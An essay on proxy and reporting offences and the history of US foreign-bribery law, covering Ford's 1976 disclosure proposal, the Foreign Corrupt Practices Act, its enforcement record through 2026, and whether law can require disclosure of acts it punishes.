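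The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the term "presumed offences" for acts that lawmakers punish because they take them as signs of another crime. In eighteenth-century England, for example, it was a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child, because lawmakers took the concealment as a sign that she had killed the child or meant to.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that proxy crimes are either unnecessary or unjust. If the harmless act makes it practically certain that the accused committed the real crime, prosecutors can use it as evidence and charge the real crime. If it does not, the proxy crime lets them punish someone without proving guilt of the real crime beyond reasonable doubt. Other critics complain that the public cannot tell from such a conviction what the person is really being punished for. Convictions may also lose their stigma if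 many harmless people have them.

The weight of Moore's objection depends partly on what punishment is for. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, contrasts retributivists, who hold that the state may punish only people who deserve it, with consequentialists, who judge punishment by its effects. Retributivists have strong reasons to insist on a high standard of proof, while consequentialists may accept a lower one in some cases.

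Kaplow and Shavell considered what would happen if examiners sometimes mistook innocent people for offenders. With the right incentives, every offender reports and receives the lower penalty, so everyone the authority punishes for failing to report is innocent.

Defenders of reporting duties reply that honest people can easily comply. Travellers who carry more than $10,000 into or out of the United States have to declare it. Bystranowski and Mungan accept that many of these travellers may be carrying lawful money, but think that filling in the form is little trouble for them. A ban on burglary tools is more intrusive, because a locksmith may have to leave useful tools at home, whereas the traveller can declare the cash and keep it. This reply is good when the rule is simple and well known, but weaker when people do not know that the rule applies to them, as when a company does not realise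 that one of its chemicals is on a list of toxic substances.

Silence can also cause its own harm. If a factory hides a chemical spill, the clean-up starts later, so the law has a reason to punish the silence even if the spill was an accident. Moore's objection is weaker in that case than when a government adopts a reporting duty only because it cannot prove bribery, since the reporting offence then really is a substitute for another crime.

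Bystranowski and Mungan would reduce the injustice by letting defendants prove their innocence of the underlying wrong. An official who accepted a gift, for example, could escape conviction by showing that he gave nothing in return. If neither side has evidence on that point, the official is acquitted under an ordinary bribery law but convicted under their rule. Their rule puts the burden of proof on the person more likely to have the evidence, as British law does with companies that fail to prevent bribery. The US Supreme Court has accepted some such shifts in the burden and rejected others.

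That defence would suit a reporting duty less well. If companies could excuse their silence by showing that a payment was honest, they would have less reason to report honest payments, and a missing report would no longer stand out. A company with a convincing cover story could also stay silent and produce the story only if caught. A defence for people who did not know of the payment or the duty would protect the blameless and weaken the duty less.

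Bystranowski and Mungan note that proxy crimes usually carry lighter sentences than the crimes they stand in for, which limits the harm to people convicted on weaker evidence. But deterrence may require a heavy penalty, such as the $50 million in the example above, and a company that failed to report an honest fee could face the same penalty. American courts have set some limits on such penalties. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines prevented the government from confiscating all the cash that a traveller had failed to declare.

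President Ford's bill could have discouraged disclosure because it would have punished a careless false report more heavily than deliberate silence. Someone unsure what a foreign agent had done with the company's money could have faced a lighter sentence for staying silent than for trying to report and getting it wrong.

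## Why did the United States consider disclosure and then ban foreign bribery?

The ban on foreign bribery grew out of the Watergate scandal. While tracing unreported corporate contributions to Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign, the Watergate Special Prosecutor found that some large companies kept slush funds, secret pools of money outside their normal accounts. Listed companies owe investors honest financial reports, so the SEC began investigating too. SEC Actions' *The Origins of the FCPA* dates the SEC's formal investigations to early 1974. The SEC was examining whether managers had accounted properly for shareholders' money, not whether the payments themselves were proper, but it soon learned that companies had also used the funds to pay officials abroad.

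The most damaging case involved Lockheed, the aircraft maker. The SEC charged that since 1970 the company had paid at least $25 million off its books to win and keep contracts with foreign governments. In August 1976 Japanese prosecutors indicted a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, for taking $1.7 million from Lockheed. The affair also shook the Dutch royal family and Italy's Christian Democrats, and it embarrassed the American government because it had guaranteed Lockheed's loans. Representative Michael Harrington complained to the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance that the company had voted its former president and vice-president pensions of $65,000 a year each. He added that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had intervened in court to limit what the public could learn about the case.

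### The SEC's voluntary disclosure programme

The SEC sued some companies and invited others to come forward. Under its voluntary disclosure programme, a company that suspected it had broken the law could ask the SEC's staff informally what it needed to tell investors. The company then committed to disclosing the payments and preventing new ones.

The number of companies admitting questionable payments rose quickly. The SEC's *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), dated 12 May, analysed disclosures by 95 companies, and the SEC had brought 14 enforcement actions by then. In September its chairman, Roderick Hills, counted more than 200 companies. The following April, Representative Bob Eckhardt opened the hearings published as the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance's *Unlawful Corporate Payments Act of 1977* (1977) by citing about 200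 companies and more than $300 million in payments. The Senate (1977) committee report that May put the number of companies above 300. By September the House of Representatives' *House Report* (1977) put it above 400, including at least 117 of the 500 largest industrial companies, and the payments at "well in excess of $300 million". The number of companies had doubled since April but the reported sum had hardly changed, so either the later disclosures involved small payments or the total was out of date.

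Not all of these companies had bribed foreign officials. Of the roughly 90 that came forward in the summer of 1976, half reported suspicious payments to private businesses abroad, and a fifth admitted bribing private customers in the United States. Another fifth had made political contributions abroad, many of them allegedly legal. But the companies were largely investigating themselves and may have missed or withheld a lot. The staff of a House oversight subcommittee found significant deficiencies in the programme and wanted companies to publish much more detail.

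Internal Revenue Service agents asked selected executives eleven questions about slush funds and asked each company's accountants to confirm the answers under penalty of perjury. By the end of June 1976, they had used the questions in 1,982 cases and identified a possible slush fund in 126, or about 6%.

Hills believed that disclosure was enough of a deterrent. President Ford told Congress that in nearly all the cases reported to the SEC, companies that discovered such payments had taken effective steps to stop them. This is weak evidence of lasting deterrence, because the companies were describing their own reforms while regulators, journalists and Congress were watching them.

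### The rival bills

Most members of Congress who took up the matter wanted a new law, but they disagreed about what it should punish. The main proposals of 1976 combined a ban, a duty to report payments, and rules on company accounts.

| Bill | Origin | Ban on bribing foreign officials | Reports of payments | Accounting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3133 | Senator William Proxmire | Yes | Public reports to the SEC of payments above $1,000 | No |
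| S. 3379 | Senator Frank Church | No | Annual public reports to the SEC of payments of "significant value" | No, but stronger auditing |
| S. 3418 | SEC | No | No | Accurate books and internal controls |
| S. 3741 | President Ford | No | Reports to the Commerce Department, public after a year | Only records needed for the reports |
| S. 3664 | Proxmire, with the SEC's proposals added | Yes | No | The same as S. 3418 |

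Proxmire's first bill, S. 3133, went further than the other proposals. Companies registered with the SEC would have had to report the amount, purpose and recipient of each payment above $1,000 to a foreign government's representatives, a political party or an agent hired to win government business. It would also have banned payments meant to buy an official's influence and any payment that was illegal in the country where the company made it, so a company could have been required to report a payment that was a crime.

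Church's bill, S. 3379, left out the ban and gave more people the means to act on reports. Companies would have had to state under oath whether each payment was legal where they made it. A business harmed by a competitor's illegal payment could have sued for up to three times its losses, unless it had recently made such payments itself. The bill also covered bribes to employees of private companies and would have required a third of each company's directors to come from outside the company. If publishing a payment would have severely harmed foreign policy, the President could have kept it secret from the public, but not from two congressional committees.

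The SEC's bill, S. 3418, targeted the slush funds themselves. It required registered companies to keep accurate books and to have internal controls, such as checks that managers had authorised each transaction and that recorded assets existed. It also prohibited falsifying the books or misleading an auditor. Hills told the subcommittee that it was hard to know what someone was thinking when he misstated the books, and that people offered all kinds of excuses. A duty to keep accurate records applied regardless of intent, much as a duty to report payments applies regardless of why a company paid.

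Accountants worried that managers would be afraid to talk to them if a careless spoken answer could be an offence. Hills replied that if the law covered only written lies, people would write less and explain more aloud. He also wanted the rule to cover outsiders such as suppliers, because outsiders had helped to deceive the auditors in many of the SEC's cases.

### The Task Force's case for disclosure

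Ford's own proposal came from a cabinet-level group that he created on 31 March 1976. The White House announced the group in *Task Force on Questionable Corporate Payments Abroad* (1976). Its chairman was Secretary of Commerce Elliot Richardson, who had resigned as Attorney General in 1973 rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

The Task Force was split at first. Richardson told Ford so on 3 June in the Commerce Department's *Recommended Initiative re "Questionable Payments Abroad"* (1976), adding that he himself favoured disclosure. Edward Schmults, a White House lawyer, also favoured it, partly for political reasons. In *The Decision Memorandum to the President on Questionable Corporate Payments Abroad* (1976), he warned that inaction would strengthen Congressional support for federal incorporation of companies and for breaking up the oil industry. According to Seidman and Scowcroft's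 *Questionable Payments Legislation* (1976), Ford approved a disclosure bill on 10 June and endorsed the SEC's accounting proposals.

The next day the Commerce Department (1976) sent Proxmire a 29-page letter in which Richardson explained the Task Force's reasoning, beginning with the limits of the SEC's programme. About 9,000 companies filed reports with the SEC, but some 30,000 American businesses exported goods, and some important ones were privately owned. Even a registered company had to disclose a payment only if it was "material", meaning that a prudent investor ought to know about it. The SEC had begun to treat many bribes as material whatever their size, because they reflected on the honesty of management. No court had yet approved that reading, and less than a year earlier the SEC had refused to treat unlawful employment discrimination the same way. New commissioners might change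 course, and Richardson did not want the law to depend on the "continued zeal or militancy of its administrators". The SEC also seldom required companies to name the people they had paid.

Richardson then explained why the Task Force opposed a ban. Prosecutors would typically need witnesses and records from other countries, where American courts could not compel anyone to produce them. Foreign governments might refuse to help, especially if the United States prosecuted subsidiaries incorporated or managed on their territory. He concluded that enforcement would be "very difficult if not impossible". His officials later added that defendants would have the same trouble getting evidence to clear themselves.

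A lawyer advising the Senate committee that produced the ban had likewise written, in an opinion attached to the committee's report, that evidence from abroad would probably be too limited for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Richard Darman, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the subcommittee that companies could also pass the illegal part of the transaction to foreign agents. The company would pay a properly recorded commission, and the agent, whom American law could not reach, would pay the bribe.

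Bribery is also hard to define. Theodore Sorensen, who had been President Kennedy's special counsel, supported the ban but gave several hard cases in an article he submitted to the subcommittee. In one, an American company needs a permit from a foreign commerce ministry, and the best lawyer in town is the minister's son. In another, a provincial governor asks the company to contribute to his favourite charity. A prosecutor enforcing a ban has to decide which of these payments are corrupt and then prove it. Under a reporting law, the company would report the legal fee or the donation and leave others to judge it.

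The Task Force also expected publicity to protect businessmen from extortion. J. T. Smith, the Commerce Department's general counsel, gave the example of a foreign official who demands $50,000. If the American says he might go to prison for paying, the official can answer that American law cannot punish him. But if the American says he would have to report the payment and the official's name, the official has to consider his own country's laws. The Task Force had surveyed 141 countries and found laws against official bribery in all but five.

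Smith's argument is strongest where prosecutors or newspapers are independent. A president who controls both has much less reason to fear being named, and some of the officials who could demand the largest bribes had that control. A foreign government might also ask the State Department to keep an embarrassing report secret.

The Task Force unanimously rejected Proxmire's proposal to combine a ban with mandatory reports, on the disputed ground that companies would not report payments for which they could be punished. It gave more serious consideration to a ban limited to countries that had agreed to exchange evidence with the U.S. Justice Department.

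A draft of this limited ban survives among Schmults's papers. It set a penalty of up to five years in prison and covered only payments that also broke the foreign country's bribery laws. A manager whose reckless supervision allowed a bribe could have gone to prison for a year, unless the company kept accurate books and had a yearly independent audit that looked for bribery. One example of how countries might cooperate is the set of procedures that the United States and Greece drew up in May 1976 for the Lockheed investigation. The two countries would share documents, help each other interview witnesses and keep the information confidential, but either could refuse a request that interfered with its own investigation.

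Richardson granted that such a ban could be enforced and would not infringe any country's sovereignty. But he doubted many governments would sign the agreements, and prosecutors would still have had to distinguish bribes from proper fees and political contributions. The Task Force thought the lasting solution was a treaty under which every country would punish bribery and share evidence. The United States had proposed one at the United Nations in March 1976, but Richardson did not expect it soon.

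### How Ford's bill would have worked

In June the Task Force still planned to ask companies to report only payments made to influence foreign officials. Under specifications kept with Schmults's memorandum, each company would have judged the purpose and likely effect of a payment before deciding whether to report it. A dishonest company could have classified its bribe as an ordinary commission, and prosecutors would have had to prove otherwise.

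The drafters had removed most of that problem by 3 August, when Ford sent the Foreign Payments Disclosure Act to Congress. The bill covered payments made for a company's commercial benefit in connection with a sale to a foreign government, a contract with one, or a decision by one of its officials. Purpose no longer mattered, so fees to agents and political contributions counted too. However, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt "regular business payments" that were consistent with the aims of the law. A broad exemption would have let companies argue again that a suspicious payment was routine.

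The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and businesses of every kind, whether or not the SEC regulated them. They also had to report payments by foreign companies that were at least half American-owned. The drafters considered more elaborate tests of control but preferred a simple one. But this meant an American company could run a foreign business with a 49% stake and not have to report that business's own payments.

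Ford's bill left the reporting threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, though the June specifications had suggested $1,000 or $10,000. A $1,000 threshold would have caught more bribes, but a $10,000 threshold would have spared companies from reporting most "grease" payments, the small sums that clerks take to stamp a form or clear a shipment. To stop companies from splitting a bribe to stay under the threshold, the bill required them to add together payments for the same transaction. With a $10,000 threshold, a company would have had to report twelve $1,000 payments made to win one contract, but not single $1,000 payments made for each of twelve contracts.

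When the subcommittee asked whether the ban on lying to auditors should have a minimum sum, Hills opposed one. Many of the SEC's cases had begun when someone traced a $500 payment that led to millions of dollars, and he feared that people would treat any threshold as permission to go up to it. His objection also applies to Ford's bill, but without a threshold, the Commerce Department would have received a report of every tip to a customs clerk.

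Each report had to state how much every named recipient had received. Smith explained that the one-year delay in publication would also give foreign investigators time to follow up before the suspects learned they had been named. The bill excluded arms sales because another 1976 law already required companies to report fees and political contributions connected with them.

The bill let the Commerce Department inspect company books and summon witnesses to find unreported payments. Failing to report a payment or filing a false report could bring criminal penalties. The bill also allowed a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for failing to report or for a careless error. Smith stressed the civil penalty because the government would not have to prove criminal intent or prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

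### The case for a ban

Sorensen called the administration's plan a "pitifully pallid response to a major moral crisis". He doubted that it would be easier to enforce than a ban, because a company that hid a bribe from prosecutors could also hide it from the Commerce Department. Smith conceded part of this in a November 1976 letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that criminal cases under Ford's bill might meet some of the same problems with foreign witnesses and records, although prosecutors would not have to prove motive. That would have done little to help them find a cash payment in another country.

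Sorensen also questioned whether the people who read the reports would act on them. Investors who cared only about profit might be content to learn that a bribe had won a large contract. Karpoff and colleagues later found that companies charged only with bribery suffered no measurable damage to their reputations, which supports his doubt. Ford's bill depended less on investors than the SEC's programme did, because foreign prosecutors and voters would also learn the names, but the United States could not make them act.

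The two sides drew different lessons from Japan and the Netherlands, which had moved quickly against their own officials after the Lockheed revelations. The subcommittee's lawyer took this as a sign that friendly governments would welcome American efforts. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer, pointed out that Washington had helped by sending evidence from its files through law enforcement channels. He thought a foreign official should face prosecutors at home, because an American trial would have to accuse him of a crime in his own country and would cause resentment. Feldman's examples show that disclosure could lead to prosecutions abroad, but both countries had independent courts and a free press, so the examples are weak evidence of what would have happened elsewhere.

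Jimmy Carter, who defeated Ford in November 1976, charged that the disclosure plan would allow companies to pay bribes as long as they reported them. He was right about American law, since the bill made no payment illegal. Ford's officials would have answered that bribery was still a crime in nearly every country where it took place, and that the reports would help the authorities there punish it. But anyone who thought American law should condemn bribery still had reason to object, and Carter's administration supported a ban.

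Another objection to disclosure was the paperwork. Schmults had worried about it in June 1976 but hoped that a suitable threshold and less frequent reports would keep it down. In 1977 the House committee objected that disclosure would require companies to report legal commissions and promotional expenses, whereas a ban would require no reports. The committee also thought that a ban would be cheaper for the government and would largely enforce itself. It was assuming that most managers would obey a law under which they were unlikely to be convicted. That was reasonable for cautious companies with good lawyers, but the committee had just counted more than 400 companies whose controls had failed.

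Businesses were divided. John Murphy, who chaired the subcommittee in 1976, said most companies welcomed a law because it would help them resist demands from foreign officials. He quoted Bank of America's president, A. W. Clausen, who called integrity the basis of a company's ability to do business. But the SEC Historical Society lists a March 1977 letter from the National Association of Manufacturers opposing that year's Senate bill.

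Some companies feared that foreign competitors would keep paying bribes and take their contracts. Feldman and Darman had seen no evidence that this would happen on a serious scale. Darman added that a law nobody could enforce would not put anyone at a disadvantage. Sorensen, who expected the ban to have some effect, accepted that American companies would lose sales in the short run, but said that other American companies had done business without bribes in every country where bribes were common.

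Sorensen's one serious reservation was that the bill made no exception for extortion. An executive might have to choose between two years in prison and losing the company's whole investment in a country. He admitted that bribers would abuse an exception, but thought courts could tell extortion from bribery, as they did in domestic cases.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

Events in Congress favoured the ban from the start. Proxmire dropped the reporting duty from his original plan and combined the ban with the SEC's accounting rules in S. 3664. His committee approved the ban in June 1976, six weeks before Ford's bill arrived, and saw no reason to start again. Church told the Senate that a simple ban was "pure tokenism" and urged it to add disclosure. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025), a history of the law, describes a September amendment as the last attempt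 to include disclosure. The Senate passed the bill on 15 September without a reporting duty.

Smith complained that neither chamber had given Ford's plan a hearing of its own. Murphy replied that it had arrived too late in the session and belonged to a different subcommittee. The House ran out of time to pass any bill that year, but after Carter's victory disclosure no longer had an administration behind it. The SEC might have supported it, since the agency wanted to keep enforcing disclosure and not police bribery. But Hills told Congress that he would not object to a ban, and the SEC got the accounting rules it had asked for.

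In 1977 both chambers passed bans, and their negotiators mainly had to settle the details. They took the law's title from the Senate, according to the House conference report. They also kept the Senate's requirements for accurate books and internal controls, which the House bill had lacked, but removed the separate offences of falsifying records and lying to auditors. The House approved the result 349 to 0 on 7 December, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 699* (1977), and Carter signed it on 19 December.

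The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for American companies and citizens to corruptly pay a foreign official, party or candidate in order to win or keep business. It also covered payments through an agent if the payer knew, or had reason to know, that the agent would pass the money on. This addressed Darman's worry about intermediaries, although prosecutors still had to show what the payer knew. Congress left grease payments legal but did not include Sorensen's exception for extortion in the text.

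In 1976, Eckhardt had pointed out that a $10,000 fine meant little to a company that expected to make a billion dollars, while two years in prison might be too harsh for an employee who followed orders. The Act raised the maximum fine for a company to $1 million and the maximum prison term to five years. It also protected ordinary employees by letting the government punish them only if the company had broken the law too.

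Companies had to record their foreign payments accurately but did not have to report them to any agency. Proxmire and the SEC thought accurate records would achieve much of what reporting would. The Senate reasoned that companies had hidden bribes by falsifying their books, so the accounting provisions would remove the usual means of concealment and make the ban easier to enforce. If a registered company recorded a bribe as a consultant's fee, the government could act against the false entry even when it could not prove what had happened abroad.

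The Act required accurate books, but a truthful entry could stay in a company's files until an auditor or investigator found it, unless the payment was important enough for investors to know about. Ford's bill would have required companies to report the amount and the recipient's name to the government within a fixed time, with public release a year later. The Act's accounting provisions also applied only to companies registered with the SEC, which left out many of the 30,000 exporters in Richardson's letter. The Act made it a crime for private companies to bribe foreign officials too, but did not require them to keep accurate books.

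## Did the ban on foreign bribery work?

Richardson's prediction that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce looked right for about twenty years. Between 1977 and 1996 the Justice Department and the SEC together brought 40 actions for foreign bribery, or two a year. Over the next twenty years they brought 428. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) takes these figures from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Clearinghouse, a Stanford University database.

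| Period | Enforcement actions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1996 | 40 | 2 |
| 1997–2000 | 12 | 3 |
| 2001–2006 | 64 | 11 |
| 2007–2016 | 352 | 35 |

Penalties grew even faster. The ten largest averaged less than $10 million in the first twenty years and $484 million in the next twenty. Two companies paid almost all of the earlier total. General Electric paid $68.5 million in 1992 over bribes in a sale of aircraft engines to Israel, and Lockheed paid about $25 million two years later. The third-largest penalty in the earlier period was $1.5 million.

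### Why there were so few cases before 1997

Richardson gave part of the explanation. Fedders (1983), then the SEC's director of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of John M. Fedders* that his staff had recently conducted ten bribery inquiries in two years. They closed six because they had too little evidence, and only one had led to an SEC enforcement action. The Justice Department pursued another, and two were still open.

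By July 1983 the SEC had brought 32 actions under the accounting provisions and only two under the ban. Some of the 32 were against companies that had exaggerated their sales or managers who had diverted company assets or awarded themselves perks. Most of the SEC's accounting cases probably had nothing to do with bribes abroad, since the clearinghouse lists only 40 foreign bribery actions by both agencies in twenty years. The 32 actions are therefore weak evidence that officials were charging the false entry when they could not prove the bribe, as Proxmire and the SEC had hoped.

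Ten inquiries in two years is also very few, given that more than 400 companies had admitted questionable payments in the 1970s. The SEC had never wanted to police bribery, and Fedders told Congress that the agency would not oppose giving the job to the Justice Department.

Brewster argues that the government chose to enforce the ban weakly. American companies complained that it put them at a disadvantage, because Germany, Britain and other exporting countries let their companies bribe foreign officials and even deduct the bribes from their taxes. Repealing the Act would have been awkward, but presidents could give businesses much of what they wanted by assigning few prosecutors and settling cases for small fines. Ronald Reagan's administration worried about the trade deficit, and his appointees were openly sceptical of the law. In the Act's first ten years, the Justice Department brought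 14 cases. One company was fined only $50,000. Roudaki (2016), in *Accounting, the cost of corruption and abuse of power*, likewise concluded that each president's agenda affected how much money the two agencies had to enforce the Act.

The timing of the change supports Brewster. Until 1997 the Justice Department left these cases to a handful of lawyers. That year it allowed all its fraud prosecutors and its regional offices to investigate them, and by 1998 it reportedly had at least 75 investigations under way. The treaty that would oblige other countries to help did not take effect until February 1999, so officials could evidently have opened many more cases without it. But settlements and convictions did not rise much until 2001, partly because investigators needed so long to find documents abroad.

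The two explanations are also connected. Evidence was hardest to get against foreign companies because their governments refused to cooperate. Prosecutors could have gone after American companies while leaving their foreign rivals alone, but few politicians would have supported that for long.

### What the OECD Convention changed

In 1976 Richardson's Task Force called a treaty the lasting solution. The United States got one in December 1997 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Countries that joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, help each other gather evidence, and forbid companies from hiding bribes in false accounts. They also promised not to let national economic interests influence enforcement.

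Each government feared losing contracts if it acted alone, so the treaty would take effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporting countries, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. Britain, France and Germany still resisted at first. Corruption scandals at home made their position harder to defend, and the campaign group Transparency International and General Electric pressed them to sign. General Electric had banned bribery after its own case and wanted competitors to face the same rules.

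American prosecutors soon began to receive the evidence that Richardson had expected them to lack. French investigators looked into bribes that the engineering company Technip had paid in Nigeria, and they passed on tips about Technip and the American company Halliburton. Britain shut down its investigation of the arms maker BAE Systems for political reasons, but American prosecutors used its findings to build their own case, and BAE paid the United States $400 million. By 2016 foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest penalties under the Act. The German company Siemens paid the largest, $800 million in 2008, and paid about as much again to the German authorities.

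Brewster concludes that the Convention made strong American enforcement politically possible because prosecutors could now charge domestic companies and their foreign rivals alike. It did much less to make other countries enforce their own laws. Most members still did little or nothing in 2015, although Germany, Switzerland and Britain had become more active.

The Convention was not the only cause of the increase. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, required listed companies to give regulators more financial information. More companies also began to report their own violations. Actions rose from about 11 a year to 35 only after these changes, and Brewster thinks Sarbanes-Oxley was almost certainly one reason. The accounting provisions also mattered in the largest cases. Siemens itself pleaded guilty to accounting offences and not to bribery.

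Richardson was therefore right that prosecutors needed help from abroad, but too pessimistic about whether they could ever get it. Even so, most bribers probably escaped. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that the authorities caught only 6.4% of likely bribers between 1975 and 2010, a period that includes the busiest year of enforcement on record.

### Did companies pay fewer bribes?

An increase in prosecutions does not show that bribery fell. In *How Should We Measure the Effectiveness of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act?*, Urofsky, Moon and Rimm argue that the best measure is how seriously companies take compliance, meaning their training, internal controls and checks on agents. By that standard they judge the Act a success. Urofsky knew the subject from prosecuting cases under the Act and later advising companies on them. But a company can have an impressive compliance programme and still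 pay bribes. In 1986, 32 large defence contractors pledged to adopt codes of conduct and train their staff to follow them. Urofsky and colleagues acknowledge that several signatories later faced charges under the Act.

In a 1995 study, the economist James Hines looked for an effect on American business using four measures, including foreign investment and aircraft exports. All four showed American activity falling after 1977 in countries where bribery was common. Hines concluded that the ban had probably weakened American companies without making bribery much less important in international business. If he was right, the ban changed what companies did even when the government was bringing two cases a year. That contradicts Darman's remark that a law nobody could enforce would put nobody at a disadvantage. However, Hines measured business rather than bribes, and other things changed in those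 countries after 1977, so his results cannot show how many bribes Americans stopped paying.

Political scientists have since tried to measure bribery directly. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam with a method that let managers answer without incriminating themselves. Each manager saw a list of activities and said only how many the company had engaged in. Only some of the lists included paying a bribe, so the difference in average answers between managers who saw that item and those who didn't gave the share of companies that had paid one. Bribery fell among companies from countries in the Convention, relative to other foreign companies, after the OECD began to monitor its members' enforcement more strictly.

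In later work with two colleagues, Jensen and Malesky found signs that companies from countries outside the Convention had responded by bribing more. A company has more to gain from bribery when its rivals have stopped bribing. These studies cover only one country, but they suggest that a ban can reduce bribery by the companies it covers while officials collect much of the same money from other companies. American companies were in the opposite position in the 1980s, when almost no other companies faced a ban.

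### The pause of 2025 and the cases since

Enforcement was already declining before Donald Trump returned to office. Enforcement actions averaged 46 a year from 2017 to 2020 and 24 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to figures in the FCPA Clearinghouse's *2024 FCPA Year in Review*. (These figures can't be added to the table above, because the Clearinghouse counts 59 actions for 2016 and Brewster counts 38.) The 26 actions in 2024 came from only ten bribery schemes. Companies disclosed 32 new government investigations in 2016 and four in 2024.

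In *Executive Order 14209* (2025), signed on 10 February, Trump told the Attorney General to open no new investigations under the Act for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review the existing ones. He objected that prosecutors were punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and making American companies less competitive. Businesses had made the same complaint about competition in the 1980s, when no other country had a similar law. By 2025 other countries had such laws too, and the Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) noted that the most significant cases had been overwhelmingly against foreign companies.

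Those guidelines ended the pause on 9 June. Under them, prosecutors were to give priority to bribery that involved drug cartels and other international criminal groups, harmed identifiable American companies, or threatened national security. They were also to look for serious misconduct, such as large bribes and elaborate concealment, and consider whether another country was willing and able to take the case. A senior official had to approve every new investigation.

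The Justice Department also had fewer people to investigate foreign bribery. In September 2025 the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) reported that the department's specialist unit had shrunk from 35 people to 10. The department brought seven actions that year, two of them against companies, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). This was the lowest level of enforcement since the law firm began counting in 2010. The SEC brought no cases for the first time since 1999, according to the journalist Jaeger.

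Prosecutors have already decided some cases based on the new priorities. In May 2026 they asked a court to dismiss charges against Indian businessmen linked to the Adani Group, whom they had accused in 2024 of a scheme involving $250 million in bribes for solar energy contracts. Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) quotes their explanation that the case did not plausibly meet any of the priorities. The prosecutors also mentioned the difficulty of prosecuting foreigners for acts abroad, much as Richardson had fifty years earlier.

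The grain company Scoular, by contrast, agreed in July 2026 to pay more than $10 million. Between 2013 and 2019, it had used customs brokers to pay Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with its shipments. Some of the money reached people associated with a cartel, though Scoular's staff did not know this. When McBride reviewed the Justice Department's list in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, Scoular's was the only corporate case dated 2026.

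Prosecutors still charge individuals. Two former sales managers and executives pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), and a judge upheld a banker's conviction for a scheme to bribe officials in Ghana. Many such cases are old. One of the men who pleaded guilty in October worked for a company that had settled in 2012, and Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, notes that investigations begun before 2025 still account for some of the current activity. If few new investigations replace them, the number of cases could keep falling for years.

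Even when prosecutors have foreign evidence, they can still struggle to use it at trial. In April 2026 a judge in Texas overturned a jury's verdict against a man accused of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. Prosecutors had shown the jury WhatsApp messages translated from Spanish but had not called the translators as witnesses. The government has appealed.

Since 2023 the United States has also been able to prosecute foreign officials who demand bribes, something American diplomats were reluctant to see in 1976. The first case came in November 2026, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), prosecutors allege that she took cash from a Tennessee company in return for appointments at the consulate. They had not publicly charged the company. This may be because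 the 1977 Act permits grease payments, while the 2023 law makes no exception for officials who take them. The alleged bribes were paid in the United States, so the case avoids most of the difficulties that worried Richardson.

### Deterrence when priorities change

A company deciding whether to pay a bribe now has to guess whether prosecutors will pursue the case as well as whether they can prove it. In the earlier example, with a $10 million gain, a $200 million penalty and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty equals the gain. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that the government will pursue such a case, the expected penalty drops to $5 million and the bribe becomes profitable. The risk also depends on who loses the contract. An American company that outbids a European rival with a bribe harms no identifiable American competitor, so prosecutors have one less reason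 to investigate.

Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and the staff cuts have weakened American enforcement, but companies cannot safely assume that this will last. The law firm Baker Botts notes that prosecutors have five years to bring a bribery charge and six to bring a criminal charge under the accounting provisions. A bribe paid in March 2025 could therefore lead to charges until March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that the lawyers and accountants who help companies comply are warning clients not to relax. It will take years to find out whether companies have listened; Scoular, for example, settled seven years after its last bribes.

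Changing priorities can also make a prosecution look political. The parent company of the voting-machine maker Smartmatic says the government charged it over alleged bribes in the Philippines partly because of its role in the 2020 American election and its lawsuits against Trump's allies. Prosecutors reply that career officials began the investigation in 2018. Whoever is right, a company that thinks prosecution depends on political favour may put more effort into winning favour than into preventing bribes.

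A reporting requirement would have depended less on prosecutors than a ban did in some respects. Under Ford's bill, companies would have had to report their payments regardless of the Justice Department's priorities. Once the reports became public, foreign prosecutors and competitors could have used them, and a later administration would still have had them on file. But companies with payments to hide would have reported them only if they expected to be punished for not doing so.

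The SEC's recent conduct suggests that such punishment could also stop. Trump addressed his order to the Attorney General and did not mention the SEC, which announced no new policy. Yet the law firm DLA Piper found that the SEC had in effect paused its enforcement of the Act and dropped many investigations. The SEC also enforces the accounting provisions, the part of the Act closest to a disclosure duty. If it can quietly stop bringing those cases, it could also quietly stop enforcing a filing requirement. Church's 1976 bill would have been harder to suspend, because injured competitors could have sued without waiting for the government.

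## Can the law demand disclosure of an act that it also punishes?

In June 1976, according to a memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library, the Commerce Department wanted a law requiring disclosure of foreign bribes and the Justice Department wanted a ban. But everyone on President Ford's Task Force opposed combining the two, because nobody would report a payment that could lead to prosecution. Richardson wrote in the Commerce Department's letter to Proxmire that the approaches "cannot be compatibly joined".

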